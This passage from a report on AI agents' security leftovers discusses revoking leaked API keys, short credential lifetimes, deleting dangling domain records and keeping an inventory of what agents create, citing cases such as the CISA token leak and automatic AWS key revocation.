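Short credential lifetimes also work only if every service the agent uses supports them. The Hacker News' *The Persistence Problem* (2025) points out that many older systems don't. An agent that works overnight would also need to renew its credentials without a person present, which would give attackers a reason to steal whatever it uses to renew them.

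### Revoking a leaked key

The earliest defence is GitHub's automatic block on commits that contain recognisable keys. GitHub reports that the block has stopped millions of secrets in public repositories, but it isn't clear how many of them worked or would have led to an attack. GitHub is also still extending the block to AI companies' keys, and added Mistral's to the default list only in August (*Secret scanning coverage updates*, 2026).

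The owner of a key leaked on GitHub has very little time to revoke it. If thieves take five minutes on average to use a key, which roughly fits the planted-key tests, the survival formula gives a 4% chance of use within 12 seconds and nearly 100% within an hour. In a demonstration by Truffle Security, an automatic program took 12 seconds to revoke a leaked GitHub token, a speed hardly any owner could match by hand.

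The UK's Ministry of Justice automatically disables AWS keys that Amazon reports as leaked. According to its *IAM exposed credential response*, this finishes within seconds of AWS detecting the leak. However, detection can take from seconds to hours, and Help Net Security reports that attackers are often faster than AWS's alerts.

Warning owners helps more slowly. Demir and colleagues emailed the organisations whose keys they had found on websites. Within two weeks, half of the keys were gone from the sites, but owners had revoked only 26%. By day 172, the number of working keys had fallen by 44%. The study had no comparison group, so some owners might have acted without the email.

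According to GitGuardian, teams leave leaked secrets in place because they fear that revoking them will cause outages. A leak in May 2026 shows how much work revocation can involve. A contractor for CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had put internal passwords and keys in a public repository. According to *CISA's Leaked Admin GitHub Token Remained Live 2 Days*, replacing them required more than ten different procedures and involved at least six suppliers. CISA took the repository down within hours of a press report, but a key that could change settings across its whole GitHub organisation still worked two days later.

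An agent's key for a single test project should be much easier to replace, if nobody has reused it elsewhere. If each agent had its own key, a company could revoke one agent's key without stopping the other agents.

### Deleting records and keeping an inventory

Deleting a domain record together with the resource it points to leaves no time for an outsider to take over the subdomain. No study seems to have measured how much this reduces takeovers in practice. The best evidence that any preventive measure works is that some hosting companies' safeguards stop outsiders from claiming abandoned names.

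An agent needs access to the company's domain settings to delete the record, and a mistake there could take the main website or email offline. It would be safer if the cloud account blocked the deletion of an app until somebody had removed the records that point to it. This would slow routine cleanup, and people might leave unused apps running to avoid the extra step.

Expiry, revocation and deletion all depend on knowing what an agent has created and who is responsible for it. An inventory provides that information, though it doesn't close any exposures by itself. When GitHub cleaned up its own leaked secrets, success depended on working out which alerts mattered and assigning each one to an owner. Reaching zero open alerts took nine months. Updating a list as the agent works should take far less effort than reconstructing one afterwards, though there are no measurements for agents.

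Such a list can easily miss the simplest exposures. The system in *Agent Authenticator* would sign a record each time an agent used a credential, so it would capture the creation of a cloud database. It would miss a web server started on a laptop or a free quick tunnel, because neither requires a credential. To catch those, a company would have to compare the machine's open ports and running programs before and after each session.
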